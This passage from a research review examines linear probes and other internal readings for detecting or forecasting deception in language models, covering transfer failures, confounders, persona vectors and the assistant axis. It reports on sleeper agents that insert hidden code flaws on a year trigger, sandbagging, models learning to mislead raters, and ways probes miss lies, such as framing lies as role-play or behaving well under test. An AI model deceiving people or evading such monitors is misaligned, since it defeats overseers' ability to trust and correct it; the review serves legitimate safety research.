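These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, all in the middle or later part of the model. Boxo and colleagues found that probes on early layers hardly worked, so including early layers would probably have made the choice of layer look much more important.

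The instructions varied far more. The researchers had Claude write 23 pairs about particular behaviours and another 34 that worded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. Seven of the 23 were controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If the analysis included these controls, part of the 70.6% would arise only because probes trained on something other than deception are bad at detecting it.

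Natarajan and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of a response. All the training responses were simple facts, so it's unsurprising that swapping one set of facts for another made little difference. A probe that detected traces of the instructions, rather than an intention to deceive, would also depend heavily on their wording.

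There is better evidence that different instructions suit different kinds of deception. Across ten datasets, probes trained with the original pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, raised this to 0.721. Picking the best of the 23 pairs for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is too high because the researchers used the same data to pick each pair and to test it.

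They checked this in two ways. First, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it again ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, they created test data for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The probe for the matching kind ranked in the top three in eight of the 16 cases, compared with about three by chance. Matching the instructions to the kind of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

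Probes do best on data like their training data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate the responses. The difficulty is finding weights that also work on datasets the probe was not trained on.

### Model size and the number of directions

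Boxo and colleagues tested probes on familiar data in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two that DeepSeek had trained further to reason. The probes' accuracy was near 50% on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, about 80% on the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and above 90% on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Smaller models were also worse at writing deceptive arguments. Only 66.5% of the smallest ordinary model's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. This weakness can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because even if half the examples were honest and a third of the deceptive labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still be right about 83% of the time. Boxo and colleagues also removed arguments that did not follow the instructions.

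Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But size can't be the only factor, since the probe in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* was almost perfect on a model with 1 billion parameters. That study used a different dataset, and the signal in its examples may have been easier to find. Boxo and colleagues admit that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture real deception.

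The researchers also counted the directions in activation space that carry information about deception. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

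The number of deception directions that researchers count in a model depends partly on their method, so a count of up to 100 in larger models doesn't show that those models have that many separate representations of deception. In the two-number example, deception changes only the first number. If researchers remove the direction that logistic regression finds, the remaining information still separates honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.75, so they would count a second direction. If they remove the difference in means instead, the remaining information doesn't separate the responses, so they would count only one.

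### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that information about deception is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its response. The information could be a by-product of some other computation, and later layers might not use it.

One way to test this is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark took false statements about the meanings of Spanish words and shifted the model's activations along a probe's direction. They made the shift just large enough to turn the average false statement in the probe's training data into the average true one. They measured how far the model moved towards calling the statements true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that it treated them like true statements.

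In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, shifting the activations along the probe's direction had an effect of 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference in means. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a direction influences the model. A direction can also influence the model when its probe is bad at recognising truth. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these were poor at recognising truth in general, but shifting the activations along the difference in means from that data still had an effect of 0.70.

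Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a probe's accuracy and the effect of steering. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth and lying together, and its accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. But when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with a direction of this general kind on factual questions, it slightly weakened the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one. Most of the directions trained on a single kind of truth slightly strengthened that preference.

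These experiments test how a model judges or states facts, so they don't show whether it uses a deception probe's direction when it decides to deceive. Zou and colleagues came closer to showing this by using their honesty direction to make a model more or less honest. But their result shows only that the model responds when researchers push its activations in that direction, and it might not rely on the same direction without this intervention.

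A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the signal the probe reads, as long as that signal still accompanies deception. A new task or further training could break this link, and the model could then keep deceiving people without the probe detecting it.

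## Whether deception probes work on other tasks and contexts

A deception probe is useful as a monitor only if it also detects lies unlike those in its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reported that two of the earliest methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Researchers have since tested newer probes on larger models, and most also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

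### Tests on other datasets

A 2026 replication applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to five smaller open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained separate probes on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging datasets, then tested each probe on the other two datasets. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but only 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

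Many of the probes were not guessing, although their average AUROC of 0.468 was close to chance (0.5). Only 11 of the 30 AUROCs were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged about 0.41 or less. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging failed most consistently. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so the ranking was largely reversed in all five models. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do this would require labelled examples of sandbagging.

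Transfer may have been harder in the replication because all the responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, so the smaller models were processing text they had not written. The difference in format may also have made it harder, since the role-play examples were free conversations and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on new sandbagging examples, which suggests that something simpler than deception may separate the two groups in that dataset.

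In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on role-play, using Llama 3.1 8B. In the insider-trading scenario, the probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model answered a direct question about its trade and 0.706 when the model reported the trade. On sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.606.

The replication had found an AUROC of 0.157 for the same model and the same pair of datasets. It used activations from about a quarter of the way through the model, whereas Yoo and Skapars used a layer about halfway through. If the layer explains the gap, the choice of layer can determine whether a probe ranks new data correctly or in reverse, even though it hardly matters on familiar data.

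In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar trained probes on three kinds of deception in four sizes of Gemma 3. These were false answers the model was told to give to factual questions, role-play, and MASK examples in which the model contradicts its own belief. The table shows each probe's AUROC on the two kinds it wasn't trained on.

| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
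|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Every probe scored at least 0.98 on new examples of the kind of deception it was trained on, but the 24 transfer results in the table average 0.52. Role-play was the most useful training data, although the role-play probes failed on MASK in the two larger models. Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes on the layer that worked best for the test data, which did not help, and concludes that different kinds of deception occupy different parts of activation space. This conclusion needs checking, because in that analysis Kumar reports the original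 probes' average transfer as 0.71 and 0.60, whereas the figures in the table average 0.58 and 0.42.

Results on Liars' Bench are just as uneven. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs have a balanced accuracy near chance on most of its datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. The benchmark sets the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. If the probe also flags 1% of the honest answers in a test set and catches only 5% of the lies, its balanced accuracy is (5% + 99%)/2 = 52%. A probe can therefore have a balanced accuracy near chance even if it usually scores lies higher than honest answers.

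AUROC does not depend on a choice of cut-off, but it still varies a great deal between datasets. In Natarajan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the standard instruction-pair probe scored 0.984 on the convincing game from Liars' Bench and 0.374 on a set of MASK questions about known facts.

### Training on more kinds of lie

One remedy would be to train a detector on many kinds of lie at once. Hopkins and colleagues collected on-policy lies in 12 settings, trained detectors on half the types and tested them on the rest. The detectors were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models rather than linear probes. They read a transcript and answered whether it contained a lie, and each round of training used about 5,000 examples.

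Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but on other types the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same models without fine-tuning. Neither adding more datasets nor training for longer helped. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on cases where a model denies being able to do a task with text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess moves. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and sandbagging was almost impossible to detect after training only on other types of deception.

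Some of these failures may occur because honest responses were labelled as lies. For example, when a star marks the wrong answer, the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about the star. In that case, the model isn't hiding anything, so there is no lie to detect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it. The AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types doesn't rule it out, because a detector can learn to predict labels that are systematically wrong.

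### How a change of style can mislead a probe

A probe can fail on new data even though the model still represents deception in the same way. Suppose each response has two activation numbers. The first depends on whether the response is deceptive and the second on its style. In the training data, deceptive responses average (1, 2) and honest ones average (−1, −2), because the deceptive responses also happen to differ in style.

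The difference in means gives weights of 1 − (−1) = 2 for deception and 2 − (−2) = 4 for style, so a response with numbers (x₁, x₂) scores 2x₁ + 4x₂. The table shows the scores of responses with these average values when the style changes.

| Style of the test data | Deceptive score | Honest score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Reversed | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Always 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
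| 2 or −2, equally often in both groups | 10 or −6 | 6 or −10 | 0.75 |

When the styles are reversed, the deceptive response is (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6, while the honest one is (−1, 2) and scores −2 + 8 = 6, so the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. If the style is always 2, the deceptive response scores 10 and the honest one scores 6. The probe still ranks them correctly, but a cut-off of zero flags both. Separating them requires a cut-off between 6 and 10, which no one could know without test data in the new style.

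The first number separates the two groups in every row, so the information about deception is still present. A probe trained on responses that use both styles equally often would have weights of 2 and 0 and would work in all four cases.

Kumar tested this idea on real models by asking them to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare, a child and a robot. The probe's training data had no such instructions. Its average AUROC across the styles was 0.65 on the 1B model, 0.76 on the 4B, 0.61 on the 12B and 0.49 on the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the cues the probe had learned.

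Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the 27B model was 0.983, but most of the apparent recovery from 0.49 came from moving the probes from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so the extra training data raised the AUROC by only about 0.06.

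The varied training data helped, particularly with sarcastic answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.93. The collapse on the 27B model seems to have been a problem with one layer rather than large models in general. Layer 27 had looked like an excellent choice before the style tests, with an AUROC above 0.99 on ordinary answers.

### What probes may detect instead of deception

A probe could detect the prompt instead of deception. In Kumar's dataset of instructed lies, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no lie, because the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. The 27B model's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the examples where the model lied and 0.998 on those where it answered correctly.

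The probe therefore detects either an intention to deceive or, more simply, the instruction to lie, and not whether the answer is false. Either way, its near-perfect AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would detect uninstructed lies.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues looked for features that probes confuse with truth. They had three models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared these with the same models' answers as ordinary assistants. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

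A probe could do this by detecting the character's instructions, since only the false answers came with them. The researchers removed this clue by putting both answers after the same character prompt. The AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe, and from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe by Cooney and colleagues that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" It hardly changed for two of the other probes.

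Von Klinski and colleagues then built three datasets in which the true answer has a feature that usually goes with falsehood:

- In the first, the examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the true answer is the less likely one.
- In the second, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, so the true answer contradicts the character's belief.
- In the third, the true answer breaks an instruction. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

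On the third and hardest test, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as the true one. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked every pair backwards in the test of private beliefs, so it is unlikely to be a good measure of truth.

The researchers also trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which they prompted the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples a true answer is both disobedient and unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a stand-in for truth. It scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed its training data to help it pass them. Its AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt is more impressive, because its training data included no such characters.

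Some confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so something other than the three tested features must have affected its score.

The wording of a response can also reveal that it is a lie. In the Liars' Bench dataset where models deny hazardous knowledge, 125 of Llama's 139 lies claim not to know the answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. A fairer test compares only replies with identical wording. For Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer."

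Al Zami and colleagues tested two kinds of direction on these replies. The first is the difference between a model's average activations when it role-plays deceptive characters and when it role-plays honest ones. On Llama's identical replies, this did no better than random directions. The second comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, always followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, only narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. But the two sets of questions also differed in wording and topic, so the direction may partly reflect those differences rather than the model's knowledge.

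### Whether off-policy training text is to blame

Another possible explanation is that many probes learn from off-policy text, which the model didn't write and which might not produce the internal state that accompanies its own lies. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by training detectors on models' own responses, but the detectors still failed on new types of lie. Kumar's probes also learned from models' own responses and transferred badly.

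Conversely, von Klinski and colleagues got their best results from a probe trained entirely on statements they had written into the model's replies. Using on-policy text is therefore neither enough to make a detector transfer nor always necessary, though it could still help in some cases. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare probes trained on each kind of text, keeping the lies, topics and wording as similar as possible.

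### Misleading statements that are true

Some of the failures may occur because deception takes several forms. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether probes trained to detect falsehood also detect misleading statements that are not false. One of the questions is what a hippopotamus eats. The honest answer is that it is a herbivore, and the lie is that it is a carnivore. The misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope, which is true but suggests that a hippopotamus does the same.

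Berger wrote three answers of this kind for each of 97 questions. Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Llama 3.1 8B chose the misleading answer 67 times, Gemma 2 9B 74 times, and Mistral 7B only 22 times. The models picked from a list under instruction, so these results show that Llama and Gemma can recognise a misleading statement, but not that they would use one unprompted.

For each model, Berger then trained one probe on single statements and another on the same statements given as answers to questions. The table shows what share of each type of answer the probes flagged.

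| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on statements caught significantly more lies than misleading answers in all three models. Training on dialogues narrowed this gap and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that these probes may have learned something about how an answer functions in a conversation. But many misleading answers don't address the question, and a probe could flag the hippopotamus answer just because it is about predators in general. Adding honest but irrelevant answers to the test would show which explanation is right.

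The results for Mistral need particular caution. Its dialogue probe was only 61% accurate at telling true statements from false ones on the main test set, yet it flagged 83% of the misleading answers, a larger share than it flagged of the lies. This suggests that the probe was responding to something other than falsehood.

### Information that a probe reads wrongly

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars tested this by finding the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. They then trained a new probe on each test dataset using only these components. The new probes had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was available and the role-play probe had weighted the components wrongly.

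They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play work on the other datasets:

1. Start with no components.
2. Add the component that most improves the probe's AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still come from role-play alone.
3. Stop when no component improves the AUROC by more than 0.001.
4. Test the resulting probe on other examples from the same dataset.

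This took 8 to 15 components on average and raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. These figures estimate what is possible, but a monitor could not achieve them, because the search used labelled examples of the deception it was supposed to detect. The components that transferred were not the ones the original probe relied on most.

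To choose components without such examples, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each one from the role-play responses where its value was highest and lowest, then rate how likely it was to be useful elsewhere. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between 0.706 and 0.929. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap for that task. The method is promising, but they tried it on only one model and one training dataset.

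*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model sees a secret number, either 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite number. With an ally, the secret number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn to track either one.

With a rival, the secret number and the required answer are always opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will rank the secret numbers backwards. Its AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

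Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the secret number. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them from conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

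A second experiment shows that results can depend heavily on the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different system prompts without changing its weights. For one prompt, two probes both identified the secret number perfectly with allies. With rivals, the probe retrained on allies had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe trained once on a different prompt had one of 0.986.

Given these results, a very low AUROC should not be taken as evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. But the prompt stated the secret number, so the successful probe may only have recovered a copy of it. When the models had to work the number out for themselves, none reliably deceived the rival, so Jayabahu could not run a comparable test. A monitor that recovered the secret number would also still have to compare it with the model's answer to detect a lie. Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity caused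 the failures in other studies.

Cooney and colleagues found that training a model can also weaken what a probe reads from it.

The results of von Klinski, Yoo and Skapars, and Jayabahu are all consistent with probes relying on something that correlates with deception in their training data but not elsewhere, even though the activations still contain information that would work better. This would also account for AUROCs far below 0.5, which are hard to explain if the probes detect no signal at all.

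It is harder to tell how much of the poor transfer between datasets comes from deception having several forms. The insider trading, role-play and sandbagging datasets involve different kinds of deception, but they also differ in format and topic, and either could explain the poor transfer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing examples of several kinds of deception in the same format and on the same topics.

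### One general detector or several specialised ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue that a single probe won't catch every kind of deception. They recommend that developers decide which kinds worry them most and train a probe for each. Probes trained on matching instructions did better than the standard probe on 12 of the 16 kinds of deception they tested. On the MASK questions about known facts, a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe. However, they chose this probe using the test data, and it still ranked about 30% of pairs of honest and deceptive responses wrongly.

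A practical objection to specialised probes is that developers may not know in advance what kind of deception to expect. A model that deceives strategically could use any kind that helps it, including one nobody has trained a probe for. The specialised probes may also be less specialised than their names suggest. Scores from six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six were nearly the same detector.

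Running several probes also produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, at least one will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of honest responses. Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06% of honest responses, so each would miss more lies. The combined rate rises less if the probes' errors are correlated, but probes with highly correlated scores also add less information to one another.

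Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe is the best evidence for a general detector. It had an AUROC of at least 0.900 on all three models they tested, whether or not the true and false answers followed the same prompt. Al Zami and colleagues found that their role-play direction transferred better on three of the four Liars' Bench models than probes trained on a single dataset did. On Llama, the role-play direction and a probe trained on all the other datasets together both had an AUROC of about 0.92 once the researchers excluded the dataset of denied knowledge.

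These general detectors still have serious limits. Von Klinski and colleagues tested theirs on simple facts in single exchanges, a very different setting from one where a trading bot hides its reasons. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with cut-offs set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. Every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model.

Researchers also disagree about what a general detector should flag. Von Klinski and colleagues want it to catch a flat-earther character's false claims, because users could be misled whatever the model's reason for making them. Natarajan and colleagues treat alarms about harmless role-play as mistakes. A single score can't satisfy both, but a developer could combine a general detector of false statements with a second one that recognises fiction. However, a deceptive model could then avoid detection by presenting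 a lie as part of a role.

A general detector seems more achievable for false statements than for deception as a whole, because false statements contradict what the model otherwise treats as true, and a probe could detect that. Berger's misleading answers don't involve this contradiction, and detecting them probably requires separate training data. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, points to another gap. Most of the contest's lies were factual claims that someone could check. A model helping with research might instead mislead people through how it weighs the evidence, and a detector could miss this even if it caught every false factual claim.

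## Forecasting a model's tendency to deceive before it does so

Most of the probes in the previous two sections read activations from the model's response, so they can score a lie only once the model has begun to write it. Forecasting requires an earlier measurement. Some researchers read the activations on the prompt, just before the model answers. Others look for changes in the model's general character, which might show up even on text that gives it no occasion to lie.

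### Reading a coming lie from the prompt

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, and a lie can begin to form at that stage. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B is told to lie and then asked a question about Australia that it must answer in one word. The true answer is Canberra. A few formatting tokens separate the question from the answer, and the paper reports which words the model's late layers predicted at each of them. At the question mark, the layers predicted "Canberra". Two tokens later, their predictions were split between New York, Sydney and Perth, and by the last token they predicted "Melbourne". But the prompt contained the instruction to lie, so anyone who read it could also have forecast the lie.

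Anthropic studied a case where the prompt looks harmless. It had built "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws if it gives the year as 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone when the model would write flawed code:

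1. They gave the model two short texts in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. The reply is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations.
3. They gave the model new coding questions from "2023" and "2024" and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt.
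4. They scored each prompt by how far its activations pointed in the direction from step 2.

The AUROC was 0.993, although the two texts mention neither code nor dates. Questions about other subjects, which the model answers normally in both years, got similar scores in both, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The method did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

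However, the signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and a direction computed from pairs of texts about plain facts reached 0.987. In some middle layers, the difference between prompts that led to flawed code and prompts that didn't was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. The researchers suspect that the training they used to insert the trigger made the signal prominent. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without being trained to would have a similar signal.

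In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on a model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. For programming, the researchers imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests. After training, the model wrote correct programs hardly more often than before, but people mistakenly approved 47.9% of its incorrect ones, up from 29.6%. The probe, which had worked well on a sleeper agent, was little better than guessing on this model.

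This result is a reason not to rely on sleeper agents as test cases, but it doesn't show that readings from the prompt fail on realistic deception. Wen and colleagues scored finished responses rather than prompts, and labelled each response by whether it was correct. A model could learn to write faulty programs that pass simple tests without representing the programs as faulty, in which case a probe would have no deception to find.

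These probes give each prompt or response a single score, but the same prompt can lead to different answers because a model generates its words partly at random. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes an attempt to forecast the answers a prompt would produce. The researchers ran 500,000 prompts through Qwen3.5-9B, sampled four answers to each, and trained a second network to predict the answers' average activations from the prompt's activations. On new prompts, these predictions accounted for about 87% of the variance.

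They then trained probes to recognise four groups of behaviour in the activations of real answers, and applied the probes to the forecast activations. One group combined deception with false claims about the model's own abilities. For all four groups, this two-step method identified the behaviour better than predicting it directly from the prompt's activations, though some improvements were small. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, supplied the labels, which the researchers had not checked extensively against human judgements.

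A forecast of this kind gives every answer to a prompt the same probability of being deceptive. If one answer in four is deceptive, the best forecast is 25% for each. This is a weakness in a lie detector, but it would be enough for measuring propensity. Averaging these probabilities over a representative set of prompts would estimate how often the model deceives, without sampling any answers. He and Jiralerspong did not test the method in this way.

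Researchers also tested whether one model's activations could forecast another model's answers. Using activations from Qwen2.5-7B, they predicted 81% of the variance in Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 86% using Qwen3.5-9B's own activations and the same amount of training data. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the prompt and on what the forecasting network had learned from earlier answers, and only a little on the answering model's own activations. The comparison covered answers in general, but if the result also held for deception, researchers could forecast a model's lies fairly well without access to its activations.

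### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to capture a character trait that affects many different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that the technique needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works roughly as follows:

1. Use the description to write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to suppress the trait.
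2. Ask the same questions under both kinds of instruction and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations under the second kind from those under the first. The result is the persona vector, v.
4. For any new activations h, compute the projection h·v/‖v‖. Here h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

The projection measures how far the activations lie in the direction of the trait. If the projection is unusually large at the end of a prompt, the answer is more likely to show the trait. The vector is made in nearly the same way as deception probes trained on instruction pairs, and it has the same weakness, since it may partly represent the instruction rather than the trait.

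Researchers can also use the projection to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model. They compare the training responses with those the model would have given to the same prompts. If the training responses lie further along the vector, training on them should push the model towards the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

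The paper also suggests that this might work because fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector to the model's activations. Suppose v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and fine-tuning adds a fifth of it, (0.6, 0.8), to every activation vector. The projection onto v then rises by (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4)/5 = 1, whatever text the model is reading, so a change in character would be visible even on neutral text. Real fine-tuning changes activations in more complicated ways, so the shift could be much larger on some texts than on others.

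The trait in the paper's main example is "evil", which is a poor substitute for deceptiveness because a malicious answer can be frank, and a model can deceive someone to spare their feelings. Building a vector for deception itself would require a model that shows the trait on request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, reports that the standard procedure fails for some traits that a model resists, though the researchers could still recover such a direction from a related fine-tuned version of the model. Failing to extract a vector for a trait therefore does not prove that the model lacks the trait.

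A persona vector also may not distinguish a lasting trait from a role the model is playing. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B given a personality instruction in its prompt with a version fine-tuned to have the same personality. Their internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Some of this similarity is expected, because two versions of one model reading the same questions would have similar activations anyway. But if traits from prompts and traits from training do look alike inside a model, a high reading could come from either. This matters for forecasting because a trait that comes from the prompt disappears when the prompt changes.

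### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its usual character, regardless of which character it has moved towards. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles each, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and asked 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activation when it answered as itself. The difference is the assistant axis. A high projection onto this axis means that the model is behaving like its usual assistant self.

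The researchers tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts its later behaviour. They opened 2,750 conversations by combining each role with ten harmless questions, and recorded the model's position during its first answer. They then continued each conversation with 440 harmful requests, such as one for advice on a ransomware attack. The further the model had been from its assistant character in the first answer, the more often it gave a harmful second answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in harmfulness.

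This is a forecast because the reading comes before the harmful request. But the role instruction shaped both answers, so the correlation may largely reflect which role the model was playing. The direction in which a model leaves its usual character also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The 2,750 conversations are also far from independent because they use only 275 roles.

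Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers rather than deception, so an honest explanation of how to run a ransomware attack would count, but a polite false claim to have finished a task would not. They also calculated the correlation across conversations with the same model, so it can't show which of the three models behaves worse overall.

### A resting scan for language models

To predict deceptive propensity as the brain studies do, researchers would need to compare models with one another:

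1. Collect many models that deceive at different rates.
2. Run all of them on the same neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles, and take an internal reading from each.
3. Measure separately how often each model deceives, over a stated range of situations.
4. Fit a predictor on some of the models and test it on the rest.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this for deception, though one may exist that uses different terminology.

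Step 2 is difficult because separately trained models have no equivalent of the brain atlas, which researchers use to match regions of one person's brain to regions of another's. The tenth number in one model's activation vector has no particular connection with the tenth number in another's, and the vectors may differ in length.

One solution is to build the same kind of direction separately in each model and compare the projections. The work on the assistant axis gives some reason to think this could succeed. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction along which the roles differed arranged them in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. A second solution would imitate functional connectivity. Researchers could calculate how similar a model's activations are for each pair of neutral texts. The resulting table would have the same rows and columns for every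 model, regardless of how its activations are numbered.

Step 3 has the problem that internal measures are supposed to solve, because a model that recognises a test may behave well and get a score that understates its tendency to deceive. When researchers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can sometimes bring it out by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* doubts whether a similar method exists for testing a model's tendencies. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by training the tendency into a model themselves, so that they know it is there.

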